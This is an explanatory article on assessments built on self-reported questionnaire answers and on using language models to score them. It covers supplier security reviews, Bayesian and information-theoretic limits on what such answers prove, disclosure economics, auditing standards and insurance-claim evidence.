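# AI audits based on what the audited party says about itself

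## How an assessment based on self-reported answers works

In an audit based on self-reported answers, the assessor reads what an organisation has written about itself instead of inspecting the organisation directly. The material is usually a completed questionnaire, sometimes with policies or other documents attached. Until recently, people did all of this reading, but companies now use language models for part of it. These are programs trained on large amounts of text, and they can read a document and write a reasoned judgement of it.

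The respondent, the party being assessed, describes its own practices in a self-report. A language model, called the assessor model, reads the self-report and returns a verdict, such as a risk score, a compliance rating, or a pass or fail.

The several names for this work are often used loosely. In a compliance assessment, the assessor decides whether a party meets a written requirement, such as an article of a law. In a risk assessment, the assessor estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. A supplier can meet every rule and still be risky to depend on. In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible gathers evidence and then judges whether stated criteria are met, so an exercise that ends with reading the answers is an audit only in a loose sense. In self-attestation, a party formally states that it meets a requirement, and the recipient accepts the statement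 without an examination, at least at first. These arrangements provide different levels of assurance, which is the confidence an assessment justifies.

### From the facts to the decision

For example, a hospital group might want to buy shift-planning software from a supplier that would hold records on several thousand employees. Before signing, the group would send the supplier a security questionnaire.

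*Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Nour Eldin, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) describes how buyers keep large stores of questions and pick a subset to suit the supplier. An online human-resources platform gets questions on data privacy and access control, while a firm that repairs hardware gets questions on physical access. Small differences in wording matter. "Is there a documented access control policy?" and "Are user access rights reviewed periodically?" cover the same topic, but a supplier with a good policy document and no reviews could truthfully answer yes only to the first.

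In March of last year, an engineer at the supplier reviewed the list of people who can open customer data. She covered the main product but not the support team's tool, where two former employees still have working accounts. The sales engineer who fills in the questionnaire asks a colleague, hears that reviews do happen, and writes that access rights are "regularly reviewed". The hospital's assessor model receives this answer with the others and an instruction to rate the risk from 0 to 10. Reviewing access rights is a control, a measure meant to reduce a risk, and the answer indicates that the control is in place. The model returns a 2 with a sensible justification. A procurement manager with thirty other suppliers waiting sees "low risk" and signs a three-year contract.

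The respondent gives an account of the facts, the model interprets that account, the verdict depends on the interpretation, and the decision depends on the verdict. The model never had the access list. It could have misread the sentence or asked what "regularly" meant, but even a perfect reading would not have revealed the two forgotten accounts.

Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, built an experiment around an assessment based on self-reported answers. They wrote one question for each of the 18 CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security. They then looked at real security assessments to learn how business partners tend to reply, and found the replies mostly positive, with some admitted limits, and often longer than the question required. Their simulated answers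 for a mid-sized technology company follow that pattern, and one includes the claim that access permissions are "regularly reviewed". Five language models rated the answers from 0 to 10, five times each in separate conversations, and 50 security and IT practitioners rated the same answers.

Before the main test, the team gave the models four simple sets of answers: all "yes", all "no", and two mixtures. The ratings matched the answers, which the team took as a sign that the models were suitable for the task. This is a fair minimum requirement, but it also means that a respondent who answers "yes" to everything, truthfully or not, can expect a matching rating.

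### Where errors enter

The hospital's verdict could be wrong because the account is false or selective, even if nobody lied. The sales engineer believed what he wrote, but he left out the support tool because nobody had told him about it. People can also misjudge their own position. Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) note in *TAI Scan Tool* that developers' own sense of how risky their AI system is does not always match its legal classification. The hospital could verify the answer by comparing it with evidence that the respondent could not freely invent, such as a dated export of the access list together with the record of which accounts the reviewer closed. Penalties for false answers also help because they give the respondent a reason to check the facts before answering. A more specific question, asking for the date of the last review and the systems it covered, would have helped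 too.

A verdict can also go wrong because of flattering framing, meaning wording, order, length or emphasis that makes an answer sound better without changing the stated facts. For example, one answer written by Pinto and colleagues describes a "well-established and effectively maintained" software inventory that gives comprehensive control. Between these claims, it mentions that the inventory covers about 85% of the company's software and that staff update it by hand. The same facts could be reported starting with the 15% of software that isn't listed. If the assessor model scores the two versions differently, its score depends on framing as well as facts. Checking the 85% against records would not expose this problem, because the figure may be accurate. The assessor has to rewrite the answers without changing the facts, run the model again and see whether the verdict changes.

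The remaining source of error is bad judgement by the model. Even when the answers are true and clear, the model may give too little weight to a missing control or misunderstand the requirement. The way to detect this is to compare its verdicts with those of experts who read the same answers. In the experiment by Pinto and colleagues, the models consistently rated the risk lower than the human practitioners did.

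These errors can add up or hide one another. An overly strict model might rate the hospital's supplier as risky for no good reason and happen to be right. Checking only the final verdict, such as by counting how many approved suppliers later suffer a breach, therefore gives little guidance on what to fix.

The person who acts on the verdict is the last safeguard, and often a weak one. Hodge (2026) reports in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams that do not review their AI tools' output are almost three times as likely to report a fine from a regulator as teams that do. This is a correlation, and teams that skip these checks may well be careless in other ways. Reviewing the output would not have protected the hospital anyway, because the model's paragraph was a reasonable reading of what the supplier wrote.

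### Two tools and what goes into them

The TAI Scan Tool, which Davvetas and colleagues built at the Greek research centre Demokritos, helps a firm check its own AI system against the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk. It is meant for small companies without a legal department, so the team kept the input short. The user first ticks boxes to indicate whether the product counts as an AI system under the Act, does anything on the list of prohibited practices, falls under one of the high-risk applications, and so on. The user then picks a role from a menu (provider or deployer, roughly maker or user) and fills in four text fields for the domain, system type, input data type and intended use.

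A language model then rewrites the description of the product as a search query. The software finds the articles of the Act closest to it in meaning and passes them to the same model, which returns a risk level (low, medium, high or prohibited) with references to the relevant parts of the law. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, bases the model's answer on the text of the law. The tool can't check whether the description matches the product, because it takes in no code, logs or test results.

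Davvetas and colleagues tested the tool on four scenarios: real-time remote biometric identification, a system for managing digital infrastructure (once as provider and once as deployer), and the behaviour of characters in a video game. It assigned the right level every time. But four cases are very few, and the team based them on the articles of the Act, so the descriptions were probably easier to classify than those a founder would write in a hurry.

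The tick-boxes come before the model's assessment, and a user who ticks a prohibited or high-risk box cannot go on to it, so the team had to run three of the four scenarios directly on the underlying software. In ordinary use, the model assesses only systems whose owners have already declared them to be neither prohibited nor high-risk. This does little harm if a firm sincerely wants to know how its system is classified, and the tick-boxes alone may tell it what it needs. But if the firm shows the result to a customer, the result serves as a self-attestation accompanied by the model's assessment.

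*Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype from IBM's research division in which a model also helps write the self-report. An employee types a few lines about a planned use of AI, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model uses this description to suggest answers to a compliance questionnaire, and the employee reviews them. A model then rates the severity of the risk related to each answer as high, medium or low, using the question and answer, a description of the risk and an average risk score. The system also uses benchmark results for the AI models under consideration, so it does not depend on the employee's account alone.

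In one worked example, the self-reported answer was that the training data included personal information. The risk score was 52%, and the model rated the risk medium based on the information provided. The explanation included the caveat that no details were given about the kind of personal information, and that such details could raise the risk. A human reviewer might well have sent the form back to get those details.

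### Who uses such assessments, and why

Supplier screening is the best-documented use. *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (Ponemon Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,465 IT and security practitioners who deal with risks from outside suppliers; 19% said their organisation had fully adopted AI for this work and 25% said partially. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed organisations use AI to vet third parties. The compliance officers' societies SCCE & HCCA cite a 2025 Moody's survey in which more than half of compliance professionals were using or trying out AI, up from 30% in 2023.

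About half of companies appear to use AI in supplier screening, but that estimate is uncertain. The text of KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026), a survey of 851 professionals, puts AI use at 50 to 58%. Yet when KPMG asked the same people how effective AI had been, only 13 to 15% chose "we do not use AI", which suggests much wider use. The results depend heavily on what respondents count as use. KPMG lists the review of suppliers' questionnaire responses among the tasks that firms automate, but a company that uses a chatbot to draft reminder emails can also say that it uses AI in supplier screening. Several of the surveys on this subject come from firms that sell software or services for supplier screening. The share of buyers who let a model set the risk rating is surely smaller than half, but none of these figures measures it separately.

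Internal audit teams, who examine their own organisation on behalf of its board, are further behind in using AI for audit testing. The IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, found in 2025 that 41% of North American audit leaders were using generative AI in their work. When Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals at a webinar, 30% were using AI for audit testing, and most of the other uses were routine tasks such as planning and drafting. *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey on a narrower task, testing the financial controls that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. It found that 4% of companies used AI for this and 58% planned to. Internal auditors can usually demand the underlying records, so a model working for them need not rely on a self-report.

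Public authorities have begun to automate the reading of self-reported answers as well. Since June 2022 the European Central Bank has used a tool called Heimdall to read the questionnaires that banks submit about candidates for senior posts. The ECB says the tool combines machine reading with translation and text analysis, and leaves supervisors more time for complex cases. Malay Mail (2022) reported that at its launch the software read text according to pre-defined rules, so it was a forerunner of today's assessor models. Groups that rate AI developers on safety also draw on material the companies wrote themselves, including published policies and survey answers.

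Self-reported answers are attractive because assessing suppliers takes so much staff time. The organisations in Ponemon Institute's survey had an average of 2,643 third parties and assessed only 36% of them. In the fuller edition from the survey's sponsor, ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), 63% of organisations said a single assessment took more than 40 hours of staff time. At 40 hours each, assessing 36% of 2,643 suppliers takes about 38,000 hours, or some twenty people working full time for a year. Few firms have nearly that many people for the work. In Ncontracts' *State of TPRM* (2026), a survey of financial firms, 63% of supplier-risk programmes had one or two dedicated employees, and about half of the firms oversaw 300 suppliers or more.

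Auditors are under similar pressure. The average Sarbanes-Oxley programme takes about 20,000 hours, according to the Deloitte survey. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* found that the share of audit teams reporting budget cuts rose from 11% to 19% in a year, and that 30% of audit leaders called their funding insufficient.

A model can read a completed questionnaire in minutes and apply the same instructions to a thousand suppliers. The strongest argument for using one is that, without it, a buyer who now assesses about a third of its suppliers would often leave the answers unread. But reading is only part of the delay. In Ponemon Institute's survey, 40% of practitioners reported a backlog of assessments, and the reasons they gave most often were incomplete information from the supplier (67%), no response from the supplier (64%) and limited resources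 (62%). On average, 27% of third parties never answered the questionnaire.

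## What an unchecked answer can and cannot prove

The hospital group's supplier said that it reviews access rights. How much this should change the buyer's mind depends mostly on how many suppliers that do no reviews would say the same. If nearly all of them would, the buyer learns almost nothing from the answer, even when it is true.

### How much a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose that 60% of the suppliers in this market review access rights, and that 98% of those say so. Suppose also that 80% of the suppliers without reviews say yes, because they lie, misread the question or trust a colleague who is wrong. Out of 1,000 suppliers, 600 have the control and 588 of them say yes. The other 400 lack it and 320 of them say yes. The buyer receives 908 yeses, of which 588 are true:

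P(control | yes) = (0.60 × 0.98) / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.588 / 0.908 ≈ 0.65

The answer has moved the buyer from 60% to about 65%.

Odds make the arithmetic easier. Before the answer, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The buyer multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a supplier with the control is to give the answer than a supplier without it. Here the ratio is 0.98 / 0.80, or 1.225, so the new odds are about 1.84, which is 65% again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, an article on the economics of information, uses this form of the rule to define good news. He calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so that the ratio is 1 and nobody who understands the situation should react to it. A yes that every supplier would give is neutral, and the yes in the example is close to neutral.

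Now suppose the buyer ignores the answer and asks for a dated export of the access list with a record of the accounts the reviewer closed. If 90% of suppliers with reviews could produce this, and 10% of those without, the likelihood ratio is 9. When a supplier does produce it, the odds that it conducts reviews rise to 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

| What the buyer sees | Share of suppliers with the control | Share of suppliers without it | Probability of the control afterwards |
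|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| "No" | 2% | 20% | 13% |
| Export produced | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Export not produced | 10% | 90% | 14% |

How much a yes proves depends almost entirely on how often suppliers without reviews say yes. If all the suppliers with reviews said yes, instead of 98%, the 65% chance that a yes is true would hardly change. If only 20% of the suppliers without reviews said yes, instead of 80%, that chance would rise to 88%. A buyer can find out how often suppliers without reviews say yes only by checking past answers, so a buyer that has never checked any does not know how likely a yes is to be true.

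Asking about the same control in several ways usually adds little evidence, because one person with one motive fills in the whole form. A sales engineer who wrongly says yes to "Do you review access rights?" will probably say yes to nine rewordings of it, so those nine answers add next to nothing. An assessment that simply counts yeses wrongly treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence, which, with a ratio of 1.225 each, would bring the probability to 92%.

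### Why a better model does not fix an uninformative questionnaire

It is tempting to think that a more capable assessor model could get more out of the same form. Up to a point it can, and information theory gives the exact limit. Write F for the facts about the supplier, A for its answers and V for the verdict. If the model computes the verdict from the answers alone, the facts can influence the verdict only by way of the answers:

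F → A → V

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then holds:

I(F; V) ≤ I(F; A)

I(F; A) is the mutual information between facts and answers, the average amount by which learning the answers reduces uncertainty about the facts. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The verdict cannot contain more information about the supplier than the answers do.

The proof takes two lines. Consider how much someone learns about the facts from the answers and the verdict together, and split that total in two ways:

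I(F; A, V) = I(F; A) + I(F; V | A)

I(F; A, V) = I(F; V) + I(F; A | V)

The last term of the upper line is zero because the model derived the verdict from the answers, so a reader who already has the answers learns nothing more about the supplier from the verdict. The last term of the lower line cannot be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(F; V) is at most I(F; A).

In the example, the buyer starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the supplier reviews access rights. The yes-or-no answer removes 0.07 bits on average, and the export would remove 0.51. A model can expand the answer into a long report with a confidence score and references to a security standard, but the report still removes at most 0.07 bits of that uncertainty on average. Whatever the model concludes from this answer alone, the justified probability after its verdict is a weighted average of 65% and 13%, so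 it cannot exceed 65%.

A better model loses less of the information in the answers when it reaches a verdict. A bare yes contains little to lose, but a long written answer can include details that a careless reader could miss. For example, one of Pinto and colleagues' simulated replies included the remark that the software inventory covered only about 85% of the company's software.

The argument also assumes that the model has only the answers to go on, which is rarely quite true. Its training data may show that the supplier had a breach two years ago, or that the access tool named in the form has no review function. If K is this outside knowledge, the limit becomes I(F; V) ≤ I(F; A, K), which can be much higher. The extra information comes from K, so someone has to check whether it is current and concerns the right company.

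Contradictions are different because they are already in the answers. A supplier might say on page 2 that it keeps no central list of accounts and on page 9 that it reviews every account each quarter. Either answer could pass alone. The inequality applies to the form as a whole, so a model that compares the two pages stays within the limit and still finds something that a tired procurement manager would miss. This mostly catches careless respondents, since anyone who has a language model check the form for consistency before sending it will not leave such contradictions in.

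Finally, the inequality assumes that respondents' behaviour doesn't change. If suppliers learn that a buyer compares each answer with the others and with last year's form, fewer may bluff, which would make the answers more informative, or they may bluff more carefully. The outcome depends on what suppliers stand to gain, a question economists have studied since the early 1980s.

### When talk costs nothing

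Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free, nobody can check it and a false message brings no penalty. Many questionnaire answers come close to this. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows some fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's message in a way that affects both. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reports only which of several ranges the fact lies in. The ranges can be finer, and the receiver better informed, when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

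A simple example shows why the messages become coarse. Suppose the strength of a supplier's security is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The buyer wants to give a rating equal to the true strength, and the supplier wants a rating ten points higher. Exact reports cannot last, because a supplier at 50 would report 60, the buyer would learn to subtract ten, and the supplier would then report 70.

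An arrangement with two vague messages can be stable, with "weak" for anything below 30 and "sound" for anything above. The buyer gives a rating of 15 on hearing "weak" and 65 on hearing "sound", the middle of each range. A supplier at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it does not care which word it uses. Suppliers below 30 prefer the lower rating and those above prefer the higher one, so each has a reason to use the right word. In this case, no arrangement with three or more messages is stable. If suppliers want 25 or more extra points, even two messages are not stable, and the buyer should ignore them.

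A supplier bidding for a contract usually wants the best rating it can get, however weak its security is. Every bidder would therefore use any phrase that earned a better rating, and the phrase would no longer distinguish strong security from weak. On this theory, all the suppliers without reviews should say yes, not just 80% of them. Real people are often more honest than that, or more afraid of exposure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models cases between free talk and facts that nobody can falsify, where senders can lie but lying has a downside for them.

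### When the respondent can hide facts but not falsify them

The prospects are much better if a respondent can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller would not gain from a false label. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box without a label must be empty, because a seller with even one apple would have mentioned it. Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with the label, and the seller's best response is to state the true number. Economists call this unravelling, because sellers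 with the best goods disclose first, then the next best, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but not misreport it. The buyer is extremely sceptical, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he heard. Similarly, when a questionnaire invites a supplier to attach its three best certificates, the reader should assume that the fourth was no better than the third.

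A buyer can write this scepticism into the assessor model's instructions by telling it to score every vague or missing answer as the worst case that answer allows. "Regularly reviewed" would then count as one review of one system at some point, which is what the hospital's supplier had done. This is a sensible default, but a vague or missing answer proves bad quality only under conditions that questionnaires often don't meet.

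Grossman warns that his result does not hold when disclosure is costly. More than a quarter of the third parties in the Ponemon Institute's survey never answered, and for a small firm facing a long form for a small contract, the most likely reason may be the time it takes to answer.

Respondents must also know the facts, and buyers must know that they do. *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts a 1985 result by Dye that if some sellers don't know their own quality, low-quality sellers can keep quiet and pass for uninformed. For example, if 60 of 100 suppliers have good access reviews and 40 have poor ones, and a quarter of each group don't know their results, the 45 informed good suppliers send their records. The 55 silent suppliers include 30 that are hiding poor reviews and 25 that don't know their results. Of those 25, 15 are good, so a silent supplier has a 27% chance of being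 good. If every supplier knew its results, that chance would be 0%.

Unravelling can also stop when buyers want different things. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers' preferences differ in certain ways, both good and bad firms may keep their quality to themselves even if disclosure is free. Such exceptions matter enough that *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, lists why sellers do not disclose voluntarily as its first theoretical issue.

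The reader also has to be sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was left out, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions. This is the most practical of the exceptions, because a buyer who never learns which silent suppliers turned out badly is in the same position as receivers who got no repeated feedback.

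### Answers that do carry weight

In the example, a "no" lowers the probability that a supplier has the control from 60% to 13%, a far larger change than a "yes" produces. Suppliers without the control are ten times as likely to say no as suppliers with it, because suppliers rarely admit to a weakness they don't have. An unchecked questionnaire is therefore much better at ruling suppliers out than at clearing them. It still misses most of the suppliers it should catch, since only 80 of the 400 without the control admit it and the other 320 pass. A supplier may also admit a harmless gap to make its other answers look honest, so the buyer should believe the admission but not trust the other answers more because of it.

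Specific claims that are easy to refute also deserve more weight than general ones. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too loose to test because nobody has said what "best" means. "We take access control seriously" is also too loose to test, but a single log file could disprove "On 14 March we reviewed the accounts on the main product and the support tool, and closed eleven." If 90% of suppliers that do reviews and only 30% of those that don't would give an answer like that, receiving it would raise the probability that a supplier does reviews to 82%. But the detail has to expose the respondent to some risk. If suppliers know that nobody will ever ask for the log, they can safely invent a date and a number, so the detail deserves no extra weight.

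An answer about something too complicated to verify can still be informative if the respondent loses money when things go wrong. Grossman treats warranties this way. A client who cannot easily judge a lawyer's skill can still judge an offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. In the hospital's case, the supplier could agree to cover losses from any breach through a former employee's account. The hospital would only need to establish later whether such a breach had happened, and would not need to understand the reviews. The promise is more expensive for a supplier with forgotten accounts, so a supplier's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't have them. In Grossman's model, buyers infer low quality from anything less than a full warranty.

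In the model, the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure, which is doubtful for software that the hospital's own staff will configure. Grossman was surprised that warranties are not more common, and remarked that he could buy theft insurance but not from the seller of burglar alarms. The penalty must also be large and likely enough to outweigh the value of the contract.

### What auditors may conclude from asking

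Financial auditors face this problem in every engagement, since their clients prepare the accounts under audit and benefit from a clean opinion. The main American standard for audit evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies. It is a useful benchmark for anyone who wants to call an assessment an audit, though it does not bind procurement departments.

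The standard defines inquiry as seeking information from knowledgeable people inside or outside the company, through anything from formal written questions to informal conversation, so a security questionnaire is a form of inquiry. Under the standard, asking company personnel "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. The hospital's model drew this kind of conclusion when it rated the supplier's risk at 2.

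Auditors can do several other things besides ask. They can inspect records, watch a process, obtain written confirmation from an outside party, redo a calculation or carry out the control again themselves. The PCAOB does not put all these methods in one order of merit, but it does rank evidence by where it comes from:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company only.
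- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that arrives through someone else.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans.
- The company's own records are more reliable when its controls over them work.

So an access list that the hospital's analyst exports during a screen-sharing call is better evidence than a spreadsheet the supplier sends by email, and both are better than a sentence about reviews. According to the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, as in the earlier example of ten yeses from one sales engineer.

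Attached documents also need checking. When the company produces the information, the auditor has to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. A newer paragraph covers electronic information that the company received from outsiders and then passed on. The auditor must find out whether the company altered it, or test the controls against alteration. The paragraph applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) by the accountants' institute WICPA. A security tester's report that the supplier's sales team sends to the hospital as a PDF is the same kind of evidence.

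Even a genuine record may prove little. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2013) cautioned audit firms that a sign-off on a review is weak evidence that the control works. The hospital's supplier could have provided an authentic form, signed by its engineer in March, that didn't mention the support tool. Professionals sometimes rely on weak evidence despite the rules. In 2022 the US securities regulator, the SEC, reported in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that inspectors had faulted some auditors for responding to a risk of fraud only by making inquiries.

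Auditors also collect a signed letter in which management confirms what it has told them. Under AU 333, the PCAOB's rule on these letters (now AS 2805), management's representations are part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the procedures that an opinion requires. The letter's purpose is to confirm and document what management said and to reduce the chance of a misunderstanding. A supplier's signed self-attestation can do the same for a buyer by recording what the supplier claimed, when, and in whose name.

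## Writing the questionnaire: what supplier security reviews have shown

In the hospital example, most suppliers said they reviewed access rights, whether they did or not. Real buyers see a similar pattern. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) reports a survey in which 81% of supplier-risk programmes said at least three-quarters of their suppliers passed the security questionnaire without exceptions. Those suppliers may all have had excellent security, but a questionnaire that nearly everyone passes does little to help a buyer tell them apart.

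### How supplier questionnaires work

Buyers were already sending security questionnaires in the late 1990s. The practice took off after 2005, when Shared Assessments developed the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, according to *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (Lee, 2025). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a newer standard form called the CAIQ. The version that Nour Eldin and colleagues used in their experiments has 260 questions in 17 areas of security.

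Few buyers send these forms unchanged. In the 2020 survey, 17% of programmes used a standard form, 42% had adapted one, and 42% said they had written their own. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute suspected that many of these "custom" forms had started from a template that had since been forgotten. About 70% of the forms had between 11 and 100 questions, and roughly one in five had more.

The supplier's security team usually fills in the questionnaire. Lee, writing for the compliance software company Vanta, estimates that each one takes 5 to 15 hours and adds that larger companies can receive hundreds a month. Answering 200 a month at five hours each would take 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to reuse last year's answers or pass the form to somebody in sales.

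The buyer's reviewer compares each answer with the requirement behind it and records an exception if the answer falls short. The typical programme in the 2020 survey had two full-time staff and assessed about 50 suppliers a year per staff member. According to Lee, some buyers count a supplier as secure simply for returning the form. In the survey, 12% of programmes relied on questionnaires alone, while 69% reviewed documents and 42% bought cybersecurity ratings.

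A bad answer is supposed to lead to a fix before the supplier starts work, but this often doesn't happen. Only 16% of the organisations in ProcessUnity's 2026 survey said that suppliers completed at least 90% of the required fixes before starting, and 18% said they completed none. Among organisations whose suppliers completed half or fewer, 66% blamed a lack of resources and 46% said the business needed the supplier immediately. Reviewers may also lack the power to insist. In the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, 49% of programmes could block a new supplier over security concerns and 28% could end an existing contract. A supplier can't see any of this from outside, so it may well hide a gap that it could have admitted without consequence.

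### How much the professionals trust the answers

The 2020 survey also found that only 14% of respondents were highly confident that their suppliers met the requirements in the questionnaire, a figure that critics of questionnaires like to quote. Help Net Security's *The current state of third-party risk management* reported the 14% as confidence in the accuracy of the answers, but a separate question asked whether respondents believed suppliers' answers, and 34% said they did. RiskRecon, which sells security ratings, and its research partner Cyentia surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk, about two-thirds of them in financial services. Many took the survey at RiskRecon's workshops, and the rest came from a professional association and a LinkedIn group.

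In the 2024 edition, 4% of 112 respondents (four or five people) were highly confident that the answers reflected suppliers' actual security. The 14% and 4% figures come from different questions, so they don't show that confidence fell.

None of these figures measures accuracy. A reviewer who has never checked an answer can as easily be too suspicious as too trusting, and people who attend workshops run by a seller of security ratings may trust questionnaires less than their colleagues do. Reviewers may also distrust questionnaires because the questions ask for too little, even if the answers are true. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute suggest, for example, that suppliers probably do manage their software vulnerabilities, as they say, but perhaps not well enough to protect the buyer.

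### Answers compared with insurance claims

Insurers and brokers can run a better test because they hold both the questionnaires and records of what went wrong afterwards. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to the broker's security self-assessment with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims data included notices of incidents that caused no insured loss.

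The analysts reduced every answer to yes or no. For some questions this meant choosing a cut-off, so that in one question about devices only the answer "75% to 100%" counted as a yes. For each question they then calculated a signal strength:

signal strength = P(claim | no) / P(claim | yes)

A value of 2 means that companies answering no were twice as likely to have a claim as those answering yes. The highest value, 5.58, was for a question on hardening, which means applying secure settings to every system. The question asked whether the company's tools enforce those settings and restore them when they change. But 96% of companies said yes, so the result depends on the few that said no.

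How much a buyer learns from each answer also depends on the share of companies that say yes. If that share is y and the signal strength is s, a company that says yes has 1 / (y + (1 − y)s) times the average risk, and a company that says no has s times the risk of one that says yes. The last two columns below apply this formula to Marsh McLennan's figures.

| Subject of the question | Share answering yes | Signal strength | Risk after "yes" (average = 1) | Risk after "no" (average = 1) |
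|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 96% | 5.58 | 0.85 | 4.72 |
| Phishing exercises at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| Software that limits local administrator rights | 35% | 2.92 | 0.44 | 1.30 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 0.53 | 1.15 |

The question about secure settings has the highest signal strength of all, but a yes lowers the estimated risk by only 15%, while a no is a serious warning. The pattern is reversed for patching. Most companies admit that they do not aim to patch within seven days, so a no changes the estimate little and a yes cuts it almost in half. An assessor model that gives one point per yes would not account for these differences. Multiplying the values for different questions together would also be wrong, as Marsh McLennan warns, because companies with one control tend to have the others.

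The results for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, were surprisingly poor. Signal strength was 1.25 for the question about remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. The two values below 1 mean that companies answering yes had slightly more claims. Only companies that said yes to all three did clearly better, with a combined value of 1.44.

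Yet MFA works very well on individual accounts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, cites a Microsoft study in which MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. One explanation in the review is that companies lose much of the benefit by applying MFA inconsistently. Another is that Marsh McLennan works with large organisations, which may face more capable attackers. The review concludes more broadly that results depend more on how a company implements a control than on whether it has one, which makes forms made up of yes-or-no questions poorly suited to assessing security.

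These comparisons show that some answers predict claims. They don't show how many answers were true, since nobody in the Marsh McLennan analysis inspected the companies' systems. False yeses would pull the signal strength towards 1, but so would an ineffective control. The answers may also reflect something else about the company. In a study cited by the review, 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on recovery, so companies that have it are probably better run in other ways too.

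Company size matters too. In a study of web-hosting providers, also cited in the review, the number of internet addresses and domains a provider managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. A small supplier with mediocre answers may therefore have fewer incidents than a large one with excellent answers, because it has less to attack.

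Outside scans avoid the problem of self-reporting but cover only systems that face the internet, such as web and mail servers. They have found useful warning signs, such as software that its maker no longer supports. The insurer Coalition reported that policyholders running such software were 3.69 times as likely to have a claim. The review describes the choice between scans and self-reports as one between good data about part of the network and poor data about all of it. A scan would not have found the two forgotten accounts in the hospital example if the support tool was open only to staff inside the company.

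### A false answer on an insurance form

Insurers used to check applicants more thoroughly before selling a policy. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes applications that required the company's written security policy and the results of intrusion tests, followed by a physical and technical examination. Such checks were no longer usual by the late 2010s, at least in Britain. For *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019), Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine underwriters, who decide whether to insure a company and at what price. Eight used self-reported application forms, seven telephoned applicants, three used external audits and one used on-site audits.

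Underwriters could still cut the premium by as much as 25% for security controls. Panda and colleagues explain that an insurer might give the discount first and check whether the answers were true only after an incident, because most policyholders never make a claim and auditing all of them in advance would waste money.

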